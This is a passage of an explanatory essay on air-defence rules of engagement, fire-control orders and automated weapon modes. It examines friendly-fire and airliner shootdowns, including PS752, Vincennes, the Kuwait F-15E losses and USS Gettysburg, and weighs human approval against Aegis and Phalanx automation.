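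Whether a crew has to ask before each shot depends on the mode of control, not on its weapons control status. Under centralised control, a higher headquarters must authorise every engagement, so even a crew on weapons tight with a clearly hostile target has to wait. Under decentralised control, the headquarters watches and steps in only when it objects. Commanders can also require different levels of approval for different targets, for example by letting a junior leader decide whether to fire at drones while a senior officer decides on piloted aircraft. When an air battle intensifies, the authority can pass down to the leader of an Avenger team, whose vehicle carries short-range missiles.

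Whether a crew may fire then depends on identifying the aircraft, which the Army does in two ways. Positive identification uses something about the aircraft itself, such as its IFF reply, its electronic emissions or its appearance to a person looking at it. Procedural identification uses where the aircraft is and what it is doing. Planners publish air routes in advance, with heights, headings and times, and a crew can treat an aircraft that follows them as friendly. Planners also switch missile engagement zones on and off.

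Neither method is safe alone. The Army points out that friend and enemy may fly the same type of aircraft, so appearance can mislead. A damaged friendly aircraft may not be able to keep to its route home, and an enemy who learns the route can use it. Procedural identification also depends on the crew's radar showing the aircraft in the right place. Weapons tight does not protect a friendly aircraft that is misidentified as hostile, as happened with Patriot crews in 2003.

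A battery may fire in self-defence under every status, but that right may not cover what the battery is there to protect. U.S. Air Force doctrine says the right "may or may not extend to defense of others", and special instructions for each operation settle whether it does. A battery on weapons hold could fire at an aircraft bombing the battery's own launchers, but might need an order before firing at one bombing the fuel depot it was protecting.

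### When contact fails

A unit goes into autonomous operation only when voice radio, data link and text chat with its headquarters have all failed. Even then, it must follow the latest rules of engagement it has. Those rules may be hours old, and the crew has no way to learn if headquarters has tightened them since.

The Army has units prepare four ways to communicate, called primary, alternate, contingency and emergency, and warns against a backup that relies on the system it is meant to replace. A crew that works through the list learns something from each failure, but a crew facing a fast missile may have time to try only one.

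### Taking the permission back

A commander can withdraw a standing permission by changing the status, for example from tight to hold. To stop an engagement that has already begun, the commander must give a fire control order, and the wording of that order determines what happens to any missile already in flight.

"Cease fire" and "cease engagement" mean the same thing in the 2022 manual. The crew stops the firing sequence against one designated target but may keep tracking it, and any missile already launched continues to the target. Commanders normally use the order to stop two units from wasting missiles on the same aircraft. For example, if one battery has fired at a bomber and a second is about to, "cease fire" keeps the second from firing while the first battery's missile continues to the bomber.

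"Hold fire" is the emergency order, used mainly to protect friendly or neutral aircraft. The crew must stop firing and, if technically possible, keep any missile in flight from reaching its target. Patriot operators can abort a missile, but the Stinger, a small, shoulder-fired heat-seeking missile, guides itself after launch and cannot be aborted.

These terms are easy to confuse. In ordinary English, "cease fire" sounds like a stronger order than "hold fire", but it lets a missile already in flight continue. "Hold fire" also sounds like "weapons hold", a standing status that does not affect missiles in flight. Crews train to keep the terms apart, but someone who realises that a friendly aircraft is about to be hit has only a few seconds to choose the right one. All of these orders also require a working link to the crew.

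### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 a missile unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 just after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's forces were expecting an American counterattack. Earlier that night they had fired missiles at American positions in Iraq, five days after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

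Iran put anti-aircraft units beside Tehran's international airport on high alert but kept the airspace open. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) identifies only one precaution, a requirement that the military clear every departure from the airport. According to World of Aviation, that rule took effect with a higher alert level at about four in the morning, and the military cleared PS752 at 6:10.

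The unit that fired was a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle with its own radar and missiles. It had recently changed position, and its crew had not realigned the system with north. Iran's initial report gave the error as 107 degrees (Binnie, 2020), and its final report gave it as 105. An error that large would show an aircraft 10 km away about 16 km from its true position. The airliner was coming from the airport, southeast of the unit, but on the operator's screen it would have appeared to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

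Within 30 seconds of detecting the aircraft, the air-defence crew tried to report it to the air defence coordination centre. Binnie writes that recordings indicate the message never arrived. The centre had cleared the same flight four minutes earlier, so a reply might have exposed the mistake. The operator received no reply and fired two missiles. According to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*, the second missile exploded 12 seconds after the first. Iranian investigators thought it probably did not affect the aircraft, whose crew had survived the first explosion unharmed and were trying to deal with the damage.

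A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 9 km in 30 seconds. If the operator believed he was looking at one, he had some reason to think he could not wait much longer for an answer. Waiting would have been safe because the airliner was harmless, but the call to the only people who could have told him so had failed.

### What Iran and Canada dispute

Iran admitted after three days that it had shot down the airliner. In its final report, in March 2021, it blamed a chain of errors by the operator: the misaligned radar, the failed call, the misidentification and the decision to fire without approval. According to AFP's *Iran report on downed Ukrainian jet absolves armed forces* (2021), the report had two paragraphs on causes. Ukraine called the report cynical, and Canada said the report contained no hard evidence.

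Canada, which had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, had a team of officials examine the case using classified intelligence and public sources. Iran had kept Canadian and Ukrainian investigators from fully studying the site, CJME reports. The team found no sign that anyone had planned the attack. It accepted much of Iran's sequence of events, including a probable misalignment of the radar, but rejected the conclusion that the operator alone was to blame. In its view, a misaligned radar should not have been enough to bring down an airliner, because functioning procedures and supervision would have caught the error.

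The timing supports Canada on this. The unit had been deployed and operating for six hours, and four other airliners had taken off immediately before PS752. If the misalignment lasted throughout, the screen would also have shown the wrong position for any of those flights that came within range. Someone comparing the screen with the airport's departures could have noticed.

The failed call remains unexplained. Iranian officers suggested that the network was overloaded. The Government of Canada found no evidence of jamming and thought that the links might have been too full, or the staff too busy to handle reports as they came in. It also asked how the missile unit would normally have learned about civilian flights, noting that the coordination centre had civilian radar data and the details of PS752, but that Iran never showed where the unit or its immediate commanders fitted into that system.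 Military clearance was supposed to protect departing airliners from the military, but it could do so only if the missile crews knew about it.

Iran says the operator needed approval to fire and launched without it. The Canadian team knew of nothing that contradicted this. It thought the high alert had probably moved authority to fire further down the chain of command than usual, but that the operator was still very unlikely to have been allowed to launch without approval from his command. Canada's view makes the claim more credible because Canada, unlike Iran, has no obvious interest in blaming one man for disobedience.

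If they are right, PS752 is poor evidence against advance permission as such, since the operator did not have it. He was supposed to ask for approval, and he fired after he asked and nobody answered. Crews who must get approval also need a rule for what to do when no reply comes, and Iran has not explained what its crews were told to do in that case. Under the American rules, one unanswered call would not have put the unit into autonomous operation.

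It is not publicly known what standing order, if any, corresponded to a weapons control status that night. A rule like weapons tight would not have saved the airliner, because the operator had apparently identified it as hostile. Weapons hold would have forbidden the shot, but both governments say he ignored a rule that already forbade it. A person decided to launch. The Canadian team calls the act deliberate, and nothing in its findings suggests that the Tor-M1 fired by itself.

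### Three American fighters over Kuwait

Just after seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking.

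Two days later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had fired three missiles and hit all three aircraft, citing three people familiar with the first findings. The term "air defences" had suggested missile batteries on the ground. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that *Air & Space Forces Magazine* had a similar account from its own sources. Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time, and one had struck a base and killed six Americans.

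The physical evidence fits a fighter better than a ground battery. Film of one F-15E shows it spinning down with its engines on fire and its vertical tails gone. The news site The War Zone (TWZ, 2026) argues that this damage and the survival of all six crew members point to small missiles fired from behind. Large surface-to-air missiles usually do more damage, although TWZ does not rule them out.

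TWZ also explains why the American crews might not have known they were under attack, in which case they could not have called for anyone to hold fire. A heat-seeking missile sends out no radar signal, so an aircraft may get no warning before the missile explodes. Even if the Kuwaiti pilot used his radar to aim, the Americans could have taken the signal for part of the hunt for drones.

It is much less clear why the pilot fired. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes footage that seems to show the Kuwaiti aircraft attacking from close enough to recognise the F-15E by eye. If the video is genuine, a misread radar signal is unlikely to explain the mistake, because a large two-engined fighter does not look much like a drone. The video still would not show that the pilot knowingly attacked an American aircraft, since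 he might have expected an Iranian fighter and believed he saw one. But he fired three missiles at three aircraft, and he could have looked again before each shot.

Later findings have added little. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, listed all three aircraft as lost to friendly fire. In December, the Associated Press report *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. On the reported account, a pilot chose to fire, but no source reports what weapons control status applied. The status matters because in American doctrine it governs fighters as well as ground batteries. A pilot on weapons free who had not recognised the F-15Es as friendly might have been within his orders, whereas on weapons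 tight he would first have had to identify them as hostile.

On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected safely. The investigation is still open, but Gordon (2026) reports in *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* that the attacker was probably another piloted F-16 and that both jets were defending ships against Iranian drones and missiles.

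## How does the Aegis system fire on rules set in advance?

A warship with the Aegis combat system can go from the first radar echo to a missile launch without anyone deciding to fire at the time, if the crew has entered the right rules beforehand. By all accounts, a person did make that decision in the shootings of the airliner over Tehran and the F-15Es over Kuwait. The US Navy developed Aegis because Soviet bombers and warships could have sent a large number of missiles at an aircraft carrier almost at once. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who ran the ballistic-missile side of the programme, said in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that live-fire failures in the 1960s had shown the Navy that its older weapons could not handle such an attack. In a 1973 briefing, Wayne Meyer, the officer in charge of the project, made reaction time one of its founding principles. By 2021, about 90 American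 ships carried the system.

### From radar echo to launch

Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres a second comes over the horizon 28 km from an Aegis cruiser. In outline, the engagement runs like this:

1. The ship's SPY-1 radar, which steers its beams electronically, picks up an echo. After a few more echoes the system opens a track with a position, height, speed and heading.
2. The command and decision computers look for an identity. They compare the track with IFF replies, with the positions that friendly aircraft report over a data link, and with any radar signals the object gives off. Operators add what they know.
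3. The system ranks the track against other threats and works out when an interceptor could reach it.
4. Somebody approves the shot, or a rule entered earlier takes the place of that approval.
5. An SM-2 interceptor leaves its launch cell and flies toward the point where the target will be. The ship sends it corrections on the way and, in the last seconds, points a radar beam at the target so that the interceptor can home on the reflection.

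The machine has to do most of this work whoever approves the shot. Druggan points out that a target has already moved by the time it appears on a screen. At 900 metres a second, it covers 90 metres in a tenth of a second. The system must predict where the target will be next and allow for small errors in the ship's own position, the radar beam and the interceptor's flight. No operator could do that by hand against several missiles at once. The crew can still keep the power to approve the shot, but its decision is only as reliable as the target identification shown on the screen.

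### Rules about tracks

A doctrine statement is a rule that tests a track's speed, height, range, bearing and identity. If the track passes every test, the system takes the action set by the rule, which may be to fire, or only to assign an identity or alert an operator. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for ships' combat system manuals in general, describes a "doctrine management function" through which people enter such rules by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions".

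The Navy keeps the real statements secret, since an enemy who knew the limits could fly just outside them. An invented one might read:

- IF the track is unknown or hostile
- AND its speed is above 250 metres a second
- AND its height is below 100 metres
- AND its range is less than 25 km
- AND its bearing from the ship is between 040 and 120 degrees
- THEN fire two interceptors at it.

The missile in the example, skimming the sea on a bearing of 080 degrees, passes every test once it is 25 km away, about 83 seconds before it would hit the ship. An airliner cruising at 10,000 metres fails the height test, which alone rules it out as a target. But a friendly fighter returning low and fast with broken IFF equipment passes every test. The crew could narrow the bearings to exclude the route that returning aircraft take, which would protect every pilot who kept to it.

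Slow targets are harder to write rules for. A propeller-driven attack drone flies at perhaps 50 metres a second, so this rule would ignore it. The crew could add a rule for low, slow tracks, but that could also match a jet about to land on an aircraft carrier, which flies at about 70 metres a second. A stiff headwind could remove much of the 20-metre-a-second difference. A ship that expects drones while its own aircraft are landing therefore depends heavily on knowing which tracks are friendly.

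### From Manual to Auto-Special

The fullest public description of the Aegis modes is in *Army of None* (2018), a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, which lists four:

| Mode | What the system does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target and guides the interceptor | Start each engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Also prepares the engagement | Decide to fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the preparation | Still act before launch |
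| Auto-Special | Fires when a track meets an active doctrine statement | Nothing, unless someone wants to stop it |

Despite the name, Auto SM keeps a person in the loop. Only Auto-Special corresponds to Patriot's automatic mode.

The captain decides which mode to use. US Navy training slides from the Federation of American Scientists show how captains delegate part of that decision through battle orders, the written instructions to a ship's officers on how to fight the ship. The slide *BATTLE ORDERS* says these should cover the choice of equipment modes and how much latitude the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting from the ship's combat information centre, has to release weapons. Another slide recommends agreeing engagement criteria in advance so that a crew can move quickly from peace to combat. *WEAPON POSTURE 1*, an old slide on readiness, allows automatic engagement "at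 command discretion", though sailors must still take some action before any weapon can fire. None of these slides is specific to Aegis. The rules on whether a captain may let a subordinate activate Auto-Special, and what approval the captain needs from superiors, are not public.

A crew can block a launch by leaving a doctrine statement inactive, returning the system to a mode that requires approval, or turning a key on the fire inhibit switch, which disables the ship's missile launchers whatever the software is doing. Once an engagement has begun, an officer can order the crew to break it off or hold fire. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the ship also automatically sends an IFF challenge before any missile shot and will not fire at an aircraft that returns the coded military reply. This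 check does not protect an airliner, which has no such code, or a friendly jet whose reply never reaches the computer.

Montgomery (2019), a US Navy commander, writes in *Trust in the Machine* that crews normally keep the switch off in peacetime and require an operator's permission for every shot. Montgomery thinks this could sink a ship. The paper opens with a fictional destroyer near a Chinese base in the South China Sea. Missiles flying at three times the speed of sound are less than five seconds away when the alarm sounds, and the crew reacts too slowly to save the ship. Missiles at that speed take about 27 seconds to cover 28 km, so if these came over the horizon at that distance, more than 20 seconds passed before the alarm.

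The story shows that requiring approval is risky, but Montgomery also describes the risk of firing without it. An accidental launch from an American ship in those waters could look to China like an attack. A captain who switches on Auto-Special for the passage protects the ship from a surprise attack that is unlikely on any given day, but accepts a small chance of starting a war by mistake. Which risk is larger depends mostly on politics, which doctrine statements cannot measure.

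### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iran also based military aircraft at that airport. About seven minutes after takeoff, the cruiser fired two missiles, which destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. A missile flying at 900 metres a second takes a seventh of that time to reach a ship from the horizon. Rogers let the aircraft pass the range at which he had first planned to shoot, while his crew radioed warnings, most of them on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor. He then turned the key that allowed the missiles to fire.

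He thought he was facing an Iranian F-14 fighter. The airliner was correctly sending a civilian IFF code, but an operator on *Vincennes* also reported a military code that the crew associated with F-14s. Fogarty thought the military code had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator's equipment was apparently still searching the area around the airport after the airliner had left.

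The crew also got the height wrong. Just before the launch, the airliner was climbing through about 12,000 feet (3,700 metres) at 380 knots, and the ship's systems recorded this correctly. But people in the combat information centre believed it was at 7,800 feet, flying at 445 knots and descending toward them. An aircraft diving at a warship looks like an attacker rather than ordinary traffic climbing away from an airport.

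Rogers later argued that a confusion of track numbers had caused this. *Vincennes* had first labelled the airliner 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had labelled it 4131. The ships' linked computers kept 4131 for the airliner and released 4474, which then went to a distant American military aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed in 4474 to check on the airliner would have got accurate data about the military aircraft instead. Later analysis of the ship's records supported Rogers. The confusion explains one wrong answer at a critical moment well, but it explains less well why, by Fogarty's account, the petty officer kept calling out falling altitudes as the aircraft approached.

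Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew had made the errors. He suggested that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data" had played a major part. Once crew members had heard that the aircraft was an F-14, they interpreted later information to fit that belief.

Critics also blame the display. The large screens Rogers was watching did not show altitude. An operator had to read it on a small screen and compare it with an earlier reading to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or diving. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed Fogarty's main findings but recommended that engineers find a way to show altitude on the large screens.

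*Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, traces the problem to the way the armed forces buy software. Contractors traditionally worked through requirements, design, coding and testing in a fixed order. The sailors who would use the product gave feedback only near the end, when changing the design was slow and expensive. The study cites an estimate, from research on military aviation mishaps, that 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that matter for safety are made at the concept stage. It accepts that people on *Vincennes* made mistakes, but argues that the development process "set end-users up to fail".

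The two explanations are compatible. A system can work as designed and still require a sailor to subtract one altitude from another during a gun battle to tell whether an aircraft is diving. But the display cannot be the whole explanation, because David Carlson, the captain of *Sides*, correctly judged the same aircraft to be no threat, and an officer on *Vincennes* itself warned that it might be a commercial flight.

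### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and narrowly missed the other. In its first statement, quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the military described "an apparent case of friendly fire" and mentioned only the jet that was lost. Steven Wills, a former naval officer, told the American Homefront Project (2025) two weeks later that the cause might be a computer problem, an electrical problem, a human problem "or a combination of all of those". The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found a combination of causes.

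*Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the carrier's strike group, but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. The two ships were supposed to train together for ten days before the deployment. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships cut this to two days. *Gettysburg* also took no part in planning the group's first air strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking ships in the Red Sea. When the strikes went ahead that evening, many people in the cruiser's combat information centre did not understand when or by what route the aircraft would return.

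The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, with drones and anti-ship missiles. According to Air Force Times, commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to shoot these down, which surprised Justin Hodges, captain of the cruiser *Gettysburg*, so much that he called his superiors to voice concern. When the aircraft headed back, people on *Gettysburg* thought all of them had already landed.

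The equipment that should have corrected this mistake was unreliable. Link 16, the data link over which friendly aircraft report their positions, failed for about three hours that evening. It came back more than two hours before the shooting, but investigators still listed a fault in its position reports among the causes. The IFF system had been failing intermittently for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know it was not working. They probably took the missing replies as evidence about the aircraft rather than as a fault on their own ship.

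Druggan had said that a system like Aegis must be available 99.99 per cent of the time, which allows about 26 minutes of downtime in a six-month deployment. Link 16 is separate equipment, but its outage one evening lasted about seven times that long.

Shortly before the shots, the crew of *Gettysburg* had reduced the ship's radar coverage to protect a helicopter that was landing on board. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was also faulty, and the cruiser's combat information centre was changing shifts. The returning jets appeared on the centre's screens as unknown tracks, and the team mistook them for anti-ship missiles.

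The ship fired twice between 23:25 and 23:26 Greenwich time. At 23:25 the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that the group had been treating as an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who follows the fighting for the strike group's admiral, gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. According to TWZ, other people called for a ceasefire, but their calls were unheard or ignored.

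Accounts of the second missile differ. TWZ reports that it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet, whose pilot had switched on the afterburners to outrun it, and fell into the sea. AP writes that the ship stopped it just before impact, and The Washington Times (2025) that it deactivated. These accounts can all be true if someone on *Gettysburg* aborted the missile at the last moment, since the jet's crew could have seen only that it missed. The five minutes of silence don't rule this out, because they concerned the strike group's staff and not the cruiser's crew.

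### Who ordered the shots?

According to the investigation, the cruiser's commanding officer made the decision to fire. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigation's conclusion that the "decision to engage was neither reasonable nor prudent". Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at RAND, told the outlet that "the order to fire on the aircraft" was inappropriate. The ship was also tracking a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

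Neither the Navy's summary nor the detailed press accounts identify the Aegis mode, but the captain most likely approved each shot in Manual, Semi-Auto or Auto SM. Investigators judged his "decision" against what he knew about the aircraft. That decision could have been to switch on Auto-Special, after which the system would have chosen its own targets, but he could hardly have known anything about a particular aircraft when he was choosing a mode. Investigators also faulted the people around him for failing to speak up forcefully before he fired.

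Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* calls the *Gettysburg* report the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released that day. The Navy removed names, punishments and many of the conclusions. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, a senior official told reporters that penalties could range from losing a watch qualification to proceedings under military law, but that he felt no obligation to publish the results. It is also unclear whether the captain was dismissed. Air Force Times says that he was "relieved" in January 2025, which in the Navy can mean either a dismissal or a routine handover, and The Washington Times says that he left after a standard two-year tour.

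Eyer wrote his account about ten months before the report came out, and it fills in some of the gaps using unnamed sources who know the systems. He says the strike group was under orders to shoot anything "not positively identified as friendly", which is close to the Army's "weapons free" status. By his account, one operator on *Gettysburg* received a friendly IFF reply from the jet that the ship later shot down, but the crew then reduced the radar for the helicopter and labelled the jet a missile when it reappeared. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar signals and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air-defence radio that the aircraft was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act.

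Eyer blames the shootdown on three software faults that delayed IFF replies, data-link positions and reports of radar signals, and that the Navy had not disclosed to the ship. He calls the shootdown inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with his own view that the crew might have prevented it by following procedures. The investigation also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to stop it. Eyer was at least partly right about the software. Navy officials later told reporters that an IFF fault had affected ships "across the board", and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

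### Is a person in the decision enough?

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) argues that requiring a person to authorise each engagement "creates a natural fail-safe". If the weapon starts to go wrong, the operator can stop it before it does more damage, whereas a fully autonomous weapon might keep firing at the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Scharre accepts that people make mistakes too, but says their mistakes will usually do less damage because the system must wait for a person before each new shot.

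The *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* incidents show that a person's approval is not enough to prevent a ship from shooting at the wrong aircraft. Rogers turned a key, and in all likelihood Hodges approved each shot. Both captains were working at a speed a person could follow. Rogers had more than three minutes, and the investigators thought that the people around Hodges had time to prevent the mistake.

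The incident gives slightly more support to Scharre's narrower argument about repeated shots. *Gettysburg* fired at a second friendly jet within about a minute of the first, so stopping for approval did not make anyone reconsider before the second shot. The ship held fire on the third aircraft, so the fail-safe may have worked late. A machine applying a bad rule might have fired at all three. The published accounts do not explain why the crew spared the third aircraft, so that decision is weak evidence either way.

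Whether Auto-Special would have done better on *Vincennes* depends on the rule it was given. Aegis had the right height for the airliner and people misread it, so a rule that fired only at low or diving aircraft would have left the airliner alone. But a captain worried about F-14s might well have written a rule for any hostile aircraft within a certain range. The crew had already decided that the airliner was hostile, so under that rule Aegis would have fired at it once it came within range.

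On *Gettysburg* the computers held the wrong information, and an automatic mode would have used it too. The crew had other sources, including the flight plan, the radio and colleagues on the carrier, but failed to use them. Breaking Defense reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* observed at the time that the cruiser had far better sensors and data links than *Vincennes*. This may have led the crew to trust the absence of a friendly marking more than they should have.

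A person adds protection when they have information that the machine lacks, time to use it, and colleagues who will interrupt. A captain who approves a shot because the screen displays "missile" adds very little, because an error that misleads the machine also misleads the captain. The same applies to a superior who can veto a shot. The strike group's staff had this power over *Gettysburg*, and investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the engagement of the second jet.

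These are also two failures from more than four decades of Aegis operations, and they cannot show how often human approval works. When an officer looks again and decides not to shoot, usually no investigation is published. The cases show that human approval is not enough to prevent such failures, but they do not show that ships would be safer without it.

### Successes in the Red Sea

The Houthis tried to hit US Navy forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and the *Gettysburg* incident, according to a chart in the investigation. More than 30 American surface warships took part in the fighting over about two years. Their crews shot down many drones and missiles using Aegis to track the targets and guide the interceptors, so in that sense the automatic features worked very often.

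The Navy has not said how many of those engagements, if any, used Auto-Special. Its officers' public statements suggest that people usually approved the shots. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American naval forces in the region, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in February 2024 that a captain had about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down an incoming ballistic missile. Cooper was describing a decision to fire, whereas a captain whose ship was in Auto-Special would have had that time to decide whether to stop a shot.

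If crews did approve most of the shots, the Red Sea is better evidence for having people work with fast machines than for letting the machines fire alone. But crews may have been able to approve them partly because of the threat they faced. Many of the drones were slow enough to leave minutes for a decision, and the Houthis seldom managed the kind of large, simultaneous missile attack that led the Navy to build Aegis. The *Vincennes* inquiry reconstructed that ship's engagement from its own recordings, so the Navy could probably count how often its crews used each mode in the Red Sea and how each engagement ended, but it has not published such a count.

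## What happens when a close-in gun has only seconds to act?

On 30 January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile got within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* in the Red Sea before the ship shot it down with its Phalanx rapid-fire gun. American officials told CNN that ships had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last mile in a little over five seconds.

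Phalanx is a close-in weapon system, a gun used against missiles that have got past a ship's longer-range defences. It fires 20-millimetre rounds from six rotating barrels and has its own radars. General Dynamics (2024), the company that first built it, calls it the only deployed weapon of its type that can search, evaluate, track, fire and check the result by itself. The claim that it is the only one is probably marketing, since Goalkeeper, a larger Dutch gun, also does all this automatically once a crew has switched it on.

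### How the gun chooses a target

The search radar sweeps the sky around the ship, and a computer checks whether each object it detects is coming closer, whether its speed is within the limits set for a threat, and whether it is on course to hit the ship or could still turn and hit it. In automatic mode, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, the system ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and opens fire at about 3,600 metres.

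A second radar then tracks both the target and the gun's own rounds, so the computer can measure how far the rounds are missing and correct the aim while the gun is still firing. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting. When the computer classifies the target as destroyed, the gun moves on to the next one.

None of these tests identifies the object's owner, so a friendly jet flying low and fast straight at the ship can pass them all, much as a friendly jet with broken IFF equipment could under the invented Aegis rule. Phalanx does not send IFF queries, and NavWeaps notes that early versions were not connected to a wider ship self-defence system. If someone elsewhere on the ship knew the jet was friendly, a sailor had to act on that by hand. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a training text, describes a later system that combines radar tracks with IFF replies and detected radio signals.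 This system can recommend firing or, in its own automatic mode, fire the ship's weapons and release decoys.

### Standby, manual and automatic

In standby mode, Phalanx has power but will not fire. In manual mode, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends firing and an operator fires the gun from a panel nearby or in the combat information centre. Phalanx's automatic mode corresponds to Patriot's.

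The table shows how much time each setting leaves, based on ranges from NavWeaps. The last row uses a distance of about a mile. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile* says the gun was designed to destroy a missile within that distance.

| Missile's distance from the ship | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 9,100 m (the system ranks the threat) | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |
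| 3,600 m (the gun can open fire) | 12 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 1,600 m (about a mile) | 5 seconds | Under 2 seconds |

Suppose an operator in manual mode takes two seconds to see the recommendation and press the button. The slower missile travels 600 metres in that time, which still leaves the gun time to engage it. The faster one travels 1,800 metres, half the distance over which the gun can hit it. One person can therefore approve firing at a slow missile, if he is at the panel and expecting it.

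An operator would not have time to approve each burst. If the rounds average 1,000 metres a second, the first ones meet the faster missile about 1.9 km from the ship, when it is roughly two seconds from impact. If the operator then took two seconds to approve a second burst, it would come too late. Pausing for approval would also disrupt the gun's aim, which it corrects by firing continuously and tracking its rounds.

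Firing at the wrong thing also uses up ammunition. General Dynamics gives the magazine capacity as 1,550 rounds and the higher rate of fire as 4,500 rounds a minute. At that rate, the gun can fire for only about 21 seconds before someone has to reload it.

### What keeps it from hitting a friend

The main safeguard is to leave automatic mode off until a threat appears. Glenn Brindel, captain of the frigate USS *Stark*, said his crew normally kept Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic mode it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*.

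A returning friendly pilot can also avoid flying directly at the ship, and the crew can take the gun out of automatic mode before the aircraft comes within range. Both precautions require the crew to know that the aircraft is coming, and the crew of *Gettysburg* did not know.

Blocked firing sectors stop the gun from shooting on certain bearings, especially those where it would hit its own ship. Protecting another ship this way is harder, because the other ship's bearing changes whenever either ship turns.

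The operator can also order the gun to hold fire, but that doesn't stop rounds already in the air. Against the slower missile, the first rounds take nearly three seconds to arrive. At the higher rate of fire, the gun will have fired about 200 rounds by then, so an operator who sees from the first hits that the target is friendly cannot stop the rest of those rounds.

For slow targets, designers put a person back in the decision. The U.S. Navy says a later version, Block 1B, adds an infrared camera and a "man-in-the-loop" system for use against small boats, helicopters and slow aircraft. Waiting for human approval is less risky with these targets because there is more time to look, and approval is more useful because they are easier to confuse with fishing boats or private planes.

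### Three times it hit the wrong thing

In October 1989 the amphibious ships USS *El Paso* and USS *Iwo Jima* were in a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. The Navy said that objects fired from *El Paso*'s Phalanx struck two sailors on *Iwo Jima*. One of them, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, the ship's navigator, died.

The usual account is that the gun hit its target, a drone, then fired again at the falling wreckage with *Iwo Jima* in the line of fire. That explanation comes from later retellings; the Navy's first announcement mentioned only unidentified objects. It is plausible, because falling wreckage can still be moving quickly toward the ship. If it is right, the computer correctly fired at the drone but should have stopped after hitting it. The tests also covered only the target, so they would not have detected a ship behind it.

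On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, gunfire from the frigate USS *Jarrett* hit the battleship USS *Missouri*. Accounts often place this during an Iraqi attack on *Missouri* with a Silkworm anti-ship missile. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* records that the missile crossed close behind the battleship and that the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot it down.

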